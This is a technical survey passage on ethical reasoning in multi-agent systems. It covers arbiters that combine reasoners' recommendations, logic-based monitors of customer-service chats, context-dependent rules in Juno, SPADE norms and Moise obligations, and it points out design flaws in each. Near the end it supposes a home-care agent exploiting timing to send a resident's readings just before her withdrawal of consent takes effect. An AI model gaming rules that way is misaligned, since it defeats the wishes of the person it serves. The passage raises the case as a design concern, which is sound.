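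The ranks also have less influence than they appear to. If the parents are at home on the first occasion, both the safety reasoner and the privacy reasoner return "yes". The arbiter sends both actions without their ranks, and this execution agent takes the first one in the list. The order of the list depends on how the arbiter stores its beliefs, so the house might warn the teenager even though safety has the better rank. Cardoso and colleagues mention that a developer could write a better selection method or, after minor changes to the framework, have the agent carry out all the approved actions.

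The printed plan also fails to delete the actions it has approved. At the second incident, the arbiter would therefore approve the warning to the teenager again, whatever the privacy reasoner now recommended. The plan for utilities does delete its choice, just before it sends the action.

### Compromises and vetoes

Because each reasoner evaluates only its own proposal, the arbiter never learns what the safety reasoner thinks of moving away or what the autonomy reasoner thinks of a warning. Suppose that the robot could also step back and call out a warning from there, and that the reasoners would score the three options like this:

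| Action | Safety utility | Autonomy utility | Weighted total (1.2 : 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn from beside the person | 3 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Move away in silence | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Step back and warn | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |

The third option has the highest total, but it is each reasoner's second choice, so neither proposes it. The arbiter chooses the first option.

To find such compromises, the arbiter could send all the proposals back to the reasoners and have each one score every proposal. This would take another round of messages. The reasoners would also need a way to assess each other's proposals, because their current rules only map a situation to an action.

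The care robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* scores every available action for both the resident's wellbeing and their autonomy. For example, when a resident misses a dose of medicine, only recording the incident gets a positive score for autonomy, on the assumption that the resident meant to skip it. Each reminder after the first gets a worse score than the one before. The robot can therefore detect when an action is acceptable on both counts, but someone still has to list the actions.

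The smart home has the same limitation with objections, because a reasoner's "no" removes only its own suggestion. Suppose that smoking by minors is illegal, the parents are out, this is the second incident, and there is too little smoke for the reliability reasoner to return "yes". The legal reasoner then recommends calling the authorities, and the others return "maybe" for their own suggestions, so the house reports the teenager. This is plainly a matter of privacy, but the privacy reasoner cannot object because it can only evaluate warning the teenager.

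Cardoso and colleagues write that this version more closely resembles the classical ethical governor, and that its arbiter vetoes recommendations. Yet in Arkin's governor, one true prohibition blocked the attack whatever the other constraints permitted. To get that effect here, a developer would have to let reasoners object to each other's suggestions and have the arbiter remove any action with an objection.

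### How far "utilitarian" and "deontic" fit

The framework calls its two decision rules "utilitarian" and "deontic". Cardoso and colleagues define utilitarianism as scoring the outcomes of actions and choosing the action with the highest score. The first rule fits this broad definition, at least if the reasoners' utilities reflect outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition of the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism, in which a good action has consequences that maximise good for the greatest number of people. The arbiter instead compares one bid from each reasoner, much like an auction, without adding up the good an action does to different people or even in different respects.

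The bids are also not guaranteed to be on the same scale. A utility of 3 means "close to a red cell" in one reasoner and "annoyed" in the other, and the multiplier has to convert between them. A developer who adds a privacy reasoner with utilities up to 10 would unintentionally make privacy the system's main concern.

The arbiter also cannot choose a lesser evil if the reasoners score harms as negative numbers, because it starts with a placeholder scored 0 and a proposal has to score higher to replace it. If the three routes of the aircraft without brakes had scores of −2, −3 and −4, the arbiter would send the execution agent the placeholder instead of the route with −2. The developer would have to shift all the utilities above zero.

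The label "deontic" is looser still. The smart home's rule in effect sorts suggestions by how strongly their proposers recommend them, which Cardoso and colleagues call a "simple form" of deontic logic. Deontic logic concerns what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and a forbidden action stays forbidden no matter who suggests it. The smart home's rule has no obligations, and its "no" does not bind the other reasoners.

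These names could mislead someone who has to approve the system. A hospital that asked for a deontic governor would probably expect a rule against disclosing records to prevent disclosure. In this framework, the rule would do so only if the developer wrote it into every reasoner that might suggest disclosing them.

### Missing, late and false replies

The arbiter waits for a reply from every reasoner that has announced itself, and the printed code sets no time limit. If one reasoner crashes or has no applicable plan, it sends no reply, and the execution agent never receives an action. It is easy to leave a case without a plan. In the printed excerpt, for example, the safety reasoner has none for a person who is out of danger and far from the robot. The full program presumably covers this case, since every run produced 200 decisions in 200 steps.

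A time limit would require a rule for what the arbiter does when a reasoner does not respond. If the arbiter carried on without the safety reasoner, the autonomy reasoner would make every decision, as it did in the run where the person stepped onto three red cells. It might be better to give the robot a default action, such as issuing a warning, for when an essential reasoner does not respond.

A late reply can also count towards the next decision, because the messages have no field that identifies the request they answer. For the same reason, the framework allows only one execution agent. Cardoso and colleagues note that supporting several would require adding the requesting agent's name to the messages.

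The listing also contains a naming error. The arbiter keeps its tally in a belief called `counter`, but the plan that handles every reply except the last tests for a belief called `count`. No such belief exists, so the plan would never apply, the tally would stay at 0, and an arbiter with two or more reasoners would wait forever.

Finally, the code does not check who sent a message. Any agent in the system could announce itself as a reasoner and propose an action with a utility of 1,000, or bypass the arbiter and send its choice directly to the execution agent. This does no harm if one team writes all the agents. A home-care agent that also receives messages from a nephew's agent would need to check the source in these plans, as it does to protect its record of consent.

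### Why several agents, and what came next

Cardoso and colleagues considered putting the governor into a single agent. They preferred several because this keeps reasoners that may conflict, such as safety and autonomy, clearly separate, and because a developer can create a new reasoner by extending the common file. Another option was a Moise organisation with a role for each kind of agent. The agents could then look up who held which role instead of broadcasting their names. Cardoso and colleagues left this for a later JaCaMo version because plain Jason was a simpler starting point.

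The separation makes it easy to see which reasoner's proposal the arbiter chose, but not why. Bremner and colleagues had abandoned a single score for their robot partly because it was hard to explain, and the utility rule reintroduces one. Cardoso and colleagues planned to have each reasoner send a formula with its proposal, giving the reasons for the proposal and the beliefs it relied on. The arbiter could use this information when choosing. They also wanted reasoners to be able to use different ethical theories, such as a utilitarian one for safety and a deontic one for autonomy.

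The arbiter would then have to compare a number with a verdict. Kolker and colleagues report that an earlier system, in which ethical theories vote on actions, had trouble with this kind of comparison. They instead base their approach on a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities. It then evaluates the choice in hindsight from each outcome, checking whether it was defensible given what the agent knew at the time.

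Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss can still defend choosing it, because they had an even chance of something far better than an apple, whereas someone who took the apple must admit passing up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the toss. An ethical theory that forbids gambling would provide an argument against it. The designer can treat the theories as equals or give one precedence, without translating one theory's judgements into the other's terms. Kolker and colleagues implemented the procedure for an automated library, using a consequentialist and a deontological theory, separately and together. Unlike the Jason arbiter, the procedure considers how likely each outcome is.

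A better way to combine recommendations does not help if the rules behind them are wrong. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher argued that having stakeholders read and sign off the rules, which developers sometimes hope will prevent this, is not enough. Their example is a smart home built with Juno, another ethical reasoner from their group. The house is on fire at night, and people can leave only if they can see. Turning the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The house follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Because people need the lights to get out, and having them on counts as slightly bad, the house is not allowed to evacuate anyone.

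Each of these rules looks reasonable by itself, and the developers had not foreseen the result. At first they could not agree on how to fix it. They later leaned towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, rather than as a step towards safety. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking both that the program always picks the least unethical option according to its theory and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios where people agree on what that is.

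Cardoso and colleagues report no formal verification of their governor. The arbiter for the radiation robot would probably pass the first kind of check, since it picks the highest score. The second kind might require the robot to always warn a person beside it who is close to radiation. With multipliers of 1.2 and 1, the arbiter fails this check when the cell is orange and the person is annoyed.

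## A monitor that checks customer-service chats against a company's code

A program can test a share trade or a robot's route directly, but it has to turn a sentence in a customer-service chat into logical facts before it can apply any ethical rule. *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot system in JaCaMo that does this and then judges whether the reply respects the company's code of ethics. Like the governor of Cardoso and colleagues, the system consists of several Jason agents, but each agent carries out one step of the check instead of assessing one ethical consideration.

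### Vague clauses and narrow rules

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, quote a real company's code, which promises that all correspondence will be "easy to understand, professional and accurate" and that staff will share a customer's details only on a "need-to-know" basis. No program can test whether a reply is professional until someone defines "professional". Costantini quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in checking software while it runs.

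Dyoub and colleagues therefore keep any clause that is clear enough to write as a rule, and collect concrete cases for the rest. People who know the field label each case as ethical or unethical, and a learning program looks for a rule that fits the labels. Their cases led to three narrow rules:

| General duty | Narrow rule |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Do not use a sensitive slogan that is irrelevant to the request |
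| Confidentiality | Do not tell one client about another without authorisation |
| Professional conduct | Do not speak badly of a competitor |

The rule about competitors applies even when the criticism is true. A customer might well want to know that a rival product contains substandard materials, but the monitor enforces the company's standards, which may differ from the customer's interests.

### Rules with exceptions

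The monitor's rules are in answer set programming (ASP), which Cointe and colleagues also used for their Robin Hood example. An ASP rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. A solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent collections of facts that the rules support. A program can have one answer set, several or none. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*, give this small program for judging health claims:

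```
unethical(A) :- answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).
ethical(A)   :- answer(A), not unethical(A).
             :- ethical(A), unethical(A).
```

Under the first rule, an answer is unethical if it makes a claim and the program has no information about a verified scientific certificate for that claim. Under the second, any other answer is ethical. The last line is a constraint because it has no conclusion. It rules out any answer set where an answer is both ethical and unethical.

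Suppose a seller tells a customer that ProductX is a healthy way to lose weight. With no certificate on record, the solver concludes that the answer is unethical. If someone then adds the fact that a certificate exists, the solver drops that conclusion and finds the answer ethical. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but in non-monotonic logics it can. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, consider non-monotonic logics suitable for ethics because most ethical rules have exceptions.

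The answer set also supplies an explanation. The user interface lists the facts behind the verdict, in this case that the reply made the claim and that there was no verified certificate for it.

### One exchange from text to verdict

In the main example of the 2021 paper, a customer asks, "what are the features of ProductX?" Six agents then handle the exchange:

1. The client agent takes the question from the customer's chat window and sends it to the chatting agent.
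2. The chatting agent shows it to an employee, who types "ProductX is environmentally friendly". The customer receives this reply.
3. The text extractor agent copies the reply and sends it to the translator agent.
4. The translator agent calls a parser written in the logic language Prolog, which returns the fact `environmentally_friendly(productX)`.
5. The ethical evaluator agent adds this fact to its knowledge base and runs Clingo, an ASP solver.
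6. The monitoring agent receives the verdict and notifies the chatting agent.

A Moise organisation gives each agent a role with one task and makes the agents perform their tasks in this order. CArtAgO artifacts provide the windows and connect the agents to the parser and the solver.

The evaluator already has a fact about the slogan and a learned rule:

```
sensitiveSlogan(environmentally_friendly(productX)).

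unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

Its knowledge base contains nothing about whether the slogan is relevant, so the solver treats it as irrelevant and derives `unethical(environmentally_friendly(productX))`. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the solver no longer derives this.

Relevance depends on what the customer asked, but the text extractor passes only the reply to the solver. If the customer had asked whether ProductX harms the environment, the solver would have received the same facts and flagged a direct answer as a violation. To prevent this, someone would have to add the relevance fact by hand.

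### Learning a rule from labelled replies

Inductive logic programming (ILP) finds rules that fit a set of examples. If *B* is the background knowledge, *E+* the positive examples and *E−* the negative ones, the program searches for a set of rules *H* such that:

```
B and H together imply every example in E+
B and H together imply no example in E-
```

Here the positive examples are replies that a trainer has labelled unethical, and the negative examples are acceptable replies. The designer also lists the conditions a rule may contain, which keeps the search manageable.

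Dyoub and colleagues taught the rule about health claims with five cases. They used ILED, an ILP program that revises its rule as new cases arrive:

| Case | Makes a claim | Has a certificate | Trainer's label | Replies that the rule now condemns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | unethical | all replies |
| 2 | yes | no | unethical | all replies |
| 3 | no | yes | acceptable | those without a certificate |
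| 4 | yes | yes | acceptable | those without a certificate |
| 5 | no | no | acceptable | those with a claim and no certificate |

The first rule was far too broad because ILED had not yet processed an example of an acceptable reply. Case 3 led ILED to add the exception for certificates, and case 5 led it to exclude replies that make no claim from the rule. The final rule matches the handwritten one.

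The slogan rule has weaker support. In 2019, Dyoub and colleagues derived it from five replies, three unethical and two acceptable, and four of the five were placeholders such as "xxx". All the unethical replies were irrelevant slogans, and neither acceptable reply was a slogan. The condition `sensitiveSlogan(V)` alone would have separated the two groups, and XHAIL, the ILP program they used, is supposed to prefer shorter rules. The exception for relevant slogans is sensible, but these examples do not support it. Adding one relevant slogan labeled "acceptable" would have supported it.

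An ILP program also cannot discover a consideration that the designer left out. In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a resident of a care home asks a robot to fetch her some insulin from another resident, Dave. From six labelled cases the robot learns this rule, which omits some routine conditions here:

```
unethical(takeInsulinFrom, Person, Time) :- not notdiabetic(Person, Time).
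```

The robot must treat Dave as diabetic unless it has information that he is not. This default is safer than that of the share traders, which treated a company as harmless unless told otherwise. But diabetes was the only consideration the designers allowed in the rule, so once the robot knows that Dave is not diabetic, the rule permits it to take his insulin without asking him.

Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve any rules that a program generates. They cite an experiment in which people could not work out a concept from the data but could correctly apply an ILP program's definition of it. Readable rules also make some mistakes easy to spot. The confidentiality rule in the 2019 paper begins `unethical(tell(V2, infoabout(V2)))`, which would forbid telling clients about themselves. The first `V2` should presumably be `V1`, the other client.

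### When the rules give no verdict

If the answer set contains neither `ethical` nor `unethical`, the evaluator opens a window for a human expert. The expert labels the case and supplies the examples, the background knowledge and the list of permitted conditions. ILED then learns a rule, and the evaluator runs the solver again.

This procedure is incompatible with the 2020 program, which treats an answer as ethical unless its rules show that it is unethical. With that default, every reply gets a verdict, so the evaluator never calls the expert and approves any reply the rules don't cover. Without the default, an ordinary reply about delivery times would get no verdict and go to the expert, because the published learned rules only identify unethical answers. A company would have to accept missed violations or constant interruptions, unless its trainers also taught the system rules for recognising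 acceptable replies.

### Attaching the monitor to a chat system

The monitor is a separate layer that reads replies from the chat window, so it can check a human employee or a chatbot. In the prototype, the check begins after the customer has received the reply, so the monitoring agent can only send a notification. In one passage of the paper, this notification goes to the client agent, but in the detailed design it goes to the chatting agent. The employee could then correct the reply, although the system has no procedure for this.

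In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021) suggest that the layer could instead act as a governor, evaluating behaviour beforehand and either prohibiting it or enforcing an alternative. The chat system would then have to hold each reply until it received a verdict. Like the governor of Cardoso and colleagues, it would also need a default for when no verdict arrived.

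### What the pilot tested

The published evidence shows that the parts of the system can work together, but not how reliably it detects violations. Dyoub and colleagues report testing the prototype only on "a small set of similar examples". They give no accuracy, false-alarm rate or response time, and say that the system needs substantial improvement and comprehensive testing before it is ready for the market.

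In the 2019 paper, XHAIL took 1.7 seconds on a laptop to learn the slogan rule and 9.4 seconds to learn all three rules in the table of duties. It scales poorly because it processes all the examples together and starts again whenever new ones arrive, so the group moved to ILED.

The group attributes the limited testing to a lack of data. Machine ethics is a young field, and privacy makes real conversations hard to obtain. They set up a website where people could describe real or invented experiences with customer service, but the 2022 paper on care robots still lists scarce examples as a challenge. *Towards Practical Ethics for AI* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) proposes a modular framework for deriving ethical rules from experience and illustrates it with two medical case studies.

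Dyoub and colleagues say they could easily prove that the monitor follows its specification, once someone has defined what ethical customer service requires. As with Ethan, such a proof would not show that the specification or the incoming facts are correct.

### From sentences to facts

The parser is the weakest part of the system. It handles only a few kinds of English sentence and a small vocabulary. An employee who wrote "ProductX is kind to the planet" would be making much the same claim, but the parser would need to have those words in its vocabulary and map them to the same fact. If the translation is empty, the evaluator's plan does not apply, because its context condition requires some text. The reply goes unchecked and nobody receives a warning.

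Current language models can handle far more varied wording. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025) turns logic puzzles into ASP programs using a language model and a parser that represents the meaning of sentences. *ASP-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for translating ordinary language into logic programs. Both concern general problem-solving rather than codes of ethics.

Unlike a logic puzzle, which states the facts needed to solve it, a chat seldom states the facts needed to apply a code of ethics, such as that a slogan is irrelevant or a claim misleading. One training example in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) is a reply telling the customer that they will become fat without the company's product. The facts supplied with it include `exploitEmotions` and `spreadFalseBelief`. A language model that produced these facts from the text would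 already have made most of the ethical judgement. The monitor could still report that the reply was unethical because it spread a false belief, but it could not explain how the model had classified the belief as false.

A developer could reduce this problem by having the model report only what each person talked about, and leaving relevance to a rule:

```
relevant(V) :- about(V, Topic), asked(Topic).
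```

The system would then have to translate the customer's question as well as the reply. In return, a reviewer could compare the model's facts with the transcript, and a customer who asked about the environment could get an answer without setting off an alarm.

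## Supplying and changing rules while agents run

The customer-service monitor can learn a rule while it runs if an expert labels a new case, but most of the other systems start with all the rules they will use. A home-care agent may run for years, and the resident's wishes, the household and the law can all change. Its designer could write several sets of rules in advance and have the agent switch between them. The agent could also consult a component that the platform supplies, or join an organisation that assigns duties to its members.

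### Juno: rules that depend on the context

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) use switching in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. They built Juno, the reasoner that Dennis and Fisher later used for the smart home that could not evacuate people from a fire. Juno combines MCAPL, the toolkit used to check Ethan, with HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), which can evaluate the same actions under several ethical theories.

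A HERA model lists the possible actions, the background facts and the consequences, with a formula for how each consequence comes about. For example, people can see if it is day or the lights are on. Juno has used two of HERA's theories:

- The utilitarian reasoner adds up the utilities of the consequences of each action and permits only the actions with the highest total.
- The Kantian reasoner applies Kant's principle that nobody should be merely a means to an end. If an action affects someone on the way to its goal, one of its goals must also benefit that person.

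A context consists of a guard and an update. The guard is a logical formula, such as `night`, and the update changes part of the ethical model while the guard is true. In a simple example, a house checks every ten minutes whether to turn off a light. Having the light off is worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep:

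| Context | Result of turning the light off | Total utility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | people can still see | 1 | turn it off |
| Evening | poor visibility | 1 − 10 = −9 | leave it on |
| Night | poor visibility | 1 + 0 = 1 | turn it off |

Day and evening use the same utilities but produce different results because the facts differ. A designer therefore needs a new set of utilities only when what matters to people changes, as it does at night.

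Juno's reasoning cycle has six phases:

1. The agent adds new percepts to its beliefs and removes those that no longer hold.
2. Inference rules add further beliefs, for instance about something the agent has to do later.
3. The agent goes back to its default ethical model and applies the update of every context whose guard is true.
4. HERA works out which actions are permissible, and the agent selects one. If there are none, it does nothing.
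5. The agent executes the action.
6. It removes beliefs that the action has dealt with.

Phase 3 must return to the default model because an update can add facts and goals but not remove them. Otherwise, the model would still contain the daytime fact "people can see" at midnight.

Several guards can be true at once, so their updates must not conflict. Suppose the night context sets the utility of seeing to 0, and a designer adds a fire context that sets it to 20 so that people can find the door. If a fire starts at night, the utility will depend on which update came last. In Juno, designers must avoid such pairs, for instance by changing the first guard to `night and not fire`. Dennis and colleagues leave other ways of resolving conflicts to future work.

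The guards also have a common problem with negation. Juno treats a missing belief as false, so if a house's smoke detector is broken, the agent acts as if there were no fire.

### What the checker proved across contexts

The main case study is a smart home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. Playing on the console keeps the children quiet. The utilitarian version turns the console on if the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian version turns it on only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children will benefit from those. If the parent wants to watch television, keeping the children quiet would use them merely as a means.

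The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions. On a quiet evening it permits all of them, so it is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the Kantian one permitted.

They then proved this property for both versions:

```
always ( B fire  ->  eventually D evacuate )
```

Here `B` means the agent believes something, and `D` means it has attempted an action. The model checker tried every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change, so it would have found rare failures, such as one that occurred only when a fire started at night while a parent was wrapping presents.

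Such a check is useful when users can edit the contexts themselves. Parents can try out a new screen-time setting, but they shouldn't test a fire rule by trial and error. If an edit breaks the property, the checker returns a sequence of events that leads to the failure, which helps the user correct the edit.

The property sets no deadline for evacuation, so a house that turned on the games console first and evacuated people later could still satisfy it. The proof applies only to these two versions. The house that failed to evacuate people used the doctrine of double effect, so a designer who changes the ethical theory has to run the checker again.

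### SPADE's normative backpack

Juno's contexts are part of one agent's program. A SPADE system can contain agents with different designs and in different programming languages, so *Towards a Distributed Platform for Normative Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Garcia-Bohigues, Cordova and colleagues, 2024) puts the rules in an add-on called a normative backpack. An agent receives one when it joins an organisation. The backpack holds the organisation's norms, the agent's private norms and the actions that the norms regulate.

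Each norm has ten fields. Three of them are an identifier, a condition that activates the norm, and an optional test of whether it is in force. The other seven appear here for two norms from a simulated taxi station:

| Field | No jumping the queue | No more customers than seats |
|---|---|---|
| Type | prohibition | prohibition |
| Reward for complying | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for violating | −1 | −5 |
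| Roles affected | driver | driver |
| Domain | queue | picking up |
| Inviolable | no | yes |
| Issuer | organisation | organisation |

The format has no separate field for values. A designer expresses a value such as benevolence as a private norm, for example a ban on being rude to customers, and lists the issuer as "Self". Garcia-Bohigues and colleagues acknowledge that values should also give an agent goals, which a list of bans cannot do.

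When an agent is about to perform a regulated action, it queries the backpack. A "normative engine" selects the norms for the agent's role and the action's domain, so it doesn't have to check the others. The engine returns the action's status (allowed, forbidden, inviolable or not regulated), the norms responsible, and the total rewards and penalties. The agent then decides what to do and notifies the backpack and the environment.

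In the worked example, a driver with four seats reaches the front of the queue, where six people are waiting. Taking them would break an inviolable norm, so the driver leaves without them. On the way to the back of the queue, the driver sees that a colleague has taken the six and that three new customers have arrived. Each customer adds 2 points and jumping the queue subtracts 1, so the driver jumps the queue for a net gain of 5.

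Turilli argued that machines need hard constraints because the threat of punishment does not affect them. This driver does respond to penalties, but only by weighing them against what it gains from breaking the rule. The penalty would have to exceed 6 points to protect the queue when three customers are waiting, and 8 points when there are four. The inviolable flag avoids this problem by letting designers mark a rule as absolute, which Ethan's ranked policy does not allow. The flag is on by default, so a designer who forgets about it gets the stricter rule. But the engine only returns information, and developers can replace the component that reasons about it, so the flag restrains only agents that developers have built to obey it.

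The printed condition of the capacity norm is `taxiCapacity >= NumClientsWaiting`. If this condition activates the norm, as the description of the format states, the norm forbids drivers from picking up customers who fit in the taxi and allows them to overload it. The comparison should be reversed.

An organisation can have prohibitions or permissions, but not both. Prohibitions let agents do anything that no norm forbids, while permissions let them do only what a norm allows. Permissions would suit the home-care agent's health readings. The software does not yet support obligations, so the taxi station's rule that drivers must take a 30-minute break would have to become a ban on picking up customers during that time.

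Developers also have to move each regulated action into the backpack, because the engine does not check actions that remain in the agent's ordinary code. Garcia-Bohigues and colleagues report no measurements of how long the checks take or how agents behave over many runs.

### Obligations from a Moise organisation

Moise, the part of JaCaMo for programming organisations, does support obligations. Moise's documentation uses the example of three agents writing a paper. Bob is the editor, and Alice and Carol are writers. The work consists of missions, which are sets of goals. In a similar example from a 2015 tutorial by Bordini and colleagues, one norm amounts to this:

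```
if    agent A is a writer  and  fewer than five agents have joined mission mCol
then  A must join mCol within one day
```

An organisational artifact, a shared object that agents can observe, interprets the norms. When the condition becomes true for Carol, the artifact creates an obligation with her name, the norm, the task and the deadline. If Carol is observing the artifact, the obligation appears among her beliefs, which can trigger a plan.

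The obligation starts as active. It becomes fulfilled if Carol joins the mission in time, unfulfilled if the deadline passes, and inactive if the norm's condition stops being true. A failure can trigger another norm, such as one that obliges the editor to take on a management mission within three hours. For some rules, the artifact can instead make a violation impossible. If a group already has its maximum of five writers and a sixth agent tries to take the role, the attempt fails and the artifact restores the previous state.

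But an event has no effect unless the programmer has written a plan for it. With the variable names changed, the tutorial's plan for an obligation to achieve a goal is:

```
+obligation(Me, Norm, achieved(Scheme, Goal, Me), Deadline)
   : .my_name(Me)
   <- !Goal[scheme(Scheme)];
      goal_achieved(Goal, Scheme).
```

The plan adopts the goal and then declares it achieved. It does not check whether the goal is harmful, conflicts with another duty or is worse for the agent than the penalty for refusing. A similar plan makes the agent join a mission when it is obliged to. For any other obligation, a fallback plan prints a message that the agent does not know what to do.

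Carol's program in the documentation is more selective, but it doesn't reason either, because her programmer chose in advance which mission she would join. One plan joins the writing mission, and another prints a message that Carol is ignoring the obligation to join any other. The program also includes a ready-made file of obedient plans, `org-obedient.asl`, but Carol's own plans come before it, so Jason selects them first.

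Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues observe in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that JaCaMo only prompts the agent with such events and provides no mechanism for reasoning about norms. In a home-care organisation, an agent that always obeyed would send the resident's readings to an insurer as readily as to the district nurse. A programmer could prevent this by having the plan pass the proposed action to an ethical judgement process, such as the one Cointe and colleagues wrote for JaCaMo, before the agent adopts the goal.

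### When a rule changes during a plan

A rule can change after an agent has begun to act on it. If the rule is in a Jason plan's context condition, the agent finishes the plan under the old rule, because the interpreter does not test the condition again. In each cycle, Juno updates its model and then chooses one action, so a new context applies from the next action. SPADE's backpack also checks individual actions.

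Checking every action is not always better. The taxi station limits continuous work to eight hours, and a driver may reach that limit with customers in the car. An agent that stopped then would comply with the limit but leave the customers by the roadside. The designer therefore has to specify whether a rule applies to work in progress and, if it does, how the agent should finish safely.

With Moise, the artifact sends a signal when an obligation becomes inactive. But the tutorial's plan has already adopted the goal by then and does not abandon it, so the programmer has to add a plan that drops the intention when the signal arrives.

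An agent can avoid some of these interruptions by looking ahead. *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (Hübner, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Jason agent that discovers norms at run time and simulates the consequences of pursuing a goal before committing to it. The agent runs a copy of itself and a copy of the normative system in a model of the environment. If its copy breaks a norm, the agent searches for another way to use its existing plans, and it drops the goal if there is none. The agent never invents a plan, because its designers treat the plan library as a safety boundary.

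They tested it on a grid with a restricted traffic zone between the agent and its destination. When the zone closed after step 10, the agent took a shortcut through part of it and left before it closed. They then changed the norm so that the zone was closed only until step 10. With the same plans, the agent waited six steps and then took the direct route.

The agent runs the simulation before it sets off, assuming that nothing else changes the environment. If a new norm appears along the way, the agent has to simulate again. The search for alternatives can also be slow because the time it takes grows exponentially, whereas the time needed to simulate the preferred route grows only in proportion to the route's length.

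Using a zone just before it closes is harmless, but acting just before an ethical rule takes effect could defeat the rule's purpose. Suppose the resident withdraws her consent to share readings with her nephew, effective at five o'clock. An agent that exploited the timing could send him all the readings at a quarter to five. It would break no norm, although the resident plainly wanted the sharing to stop.

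### When agents have different versions

Suppose the resident had also allowed the district nurse's agent to share her readings with the nephew. If she changes her mind and only the home-care agent is told, the nephew can still get the readings from the nurse's agent, which is following its old rules. Another agent that applied the new rule would judge the nurse's agent unethical, although the fault lies in how the change was distributed.

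A Moise artifact reduces this risk by keeping the norms in one place, and all the agents that observe it receive the resulting obligations. Agents that lose their connection to it may act on old beliefs. SPADE gives each agent its own backpack, and a norm's ten fields do not include a version number or a date. A designer could add both and have agents compare them before exchanging private data. If the versions differed, the agents could follow the stricter one until they obtained the latest.

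The latest statement does not always replace the earlier ones, however. People often add an exception without meaning to cancel everything else they have said. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, therefore consider both the order of a person's statements and how much each one covers. Their examples concern a woman called Karli and her medical records:

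| Earlier statement | Later statement | What the agent may share |
|---|---|---|
| Share nothing | Her husband may know her prescriptions | only her prescriptions, with her husband |
| Her children must know her health conditions | Share nothing | nothing, even with her children |
| Her husband must not know her prescriptions | Share her records | her records, but not her prescriptions with her husband |

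A permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader ban. A later ban cancels a permission if the ban covers everything the permission does. If a ban covers only part of a permission, the ban applies to that part, whichever came first. For sensitive information, the agent also assumes sharing is forbidden unless the person has allowed it. The agent checks the result as a precondition of its plan, much like a context condition in Jason.

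Olson and colleagues tested this with SocialBot, an agent that answers questions about people's preferences. It answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered each type of conflict. The designers decided which answers were correct, so the test shows that the program applies their rules, but not that the rules match what people mean. In the second row of the table, Karli may have forgotten about her children, and the agent could ask her. The method also treats "must share" as "may share", so the agent would not contact the children on its own initiative.

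### Who may issue a rule

An agent that accepts new rules needs a way to determine who has the authority to make them. SPADE's issuer field marks a norm as coming from the agent itself, society or the organisation. But the engine checks the organisation's norms and the agent's private ones as a single set, and Garcia-Bohigues and colleagues describe no order of precedence among issuers. The field is also only a label, so the platform would need something like a digital signature to prove where a norm came from.

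The tutorial's obligation plan has a more serious gap, because it accepts obligations from any source. The nephew's agent could send a made-up obligation to share the readings in a "tell" message, just as it could send a false record of consent, and the receiving agent would adopt the goal as if the organisation had issued the obligation. The programmer can prevent this by adding the annotation `[source(percept)]` to the plan's trigger, which restricts it to beliefs that come from perception.

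SocialBot stores each person's statements separately and consults only those of the person whom the information concerns. Only Karli can therefore change her rules. This approach is less suitable for information that concerns several people. For example, a record of Karli's inherited disease also reveals something about her children, and Olson and colleagues note that their method cannot weigh one person's norms against another's.

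Dennis and colleagues point out that a system may have to obey legal and social constraints whatever its user prefers. They also ask who helps decide the rules and, more importantly, who is left out. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes BDI agents that account for the jurisdiction they work in and accept updates to their norms under human oversight.

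### Negotiated preferences and fixed limits

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that designers cannot settle people's ethical preferences in advance, because these differ between people, change with the situation and often conflict. They argue that a system should instead collect preferences while it runs, keep them up to date and negotiate a compromise among the people it affects.

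They want some requirements to be non-negotiable, so they adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the requirements of law, regulation and safety, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but people can reasonably disagree about how to balance good data against nearby residents' privacy and disturbance to wildlife. The right balance may also differ between a village and a nature reserve, or between seasons.

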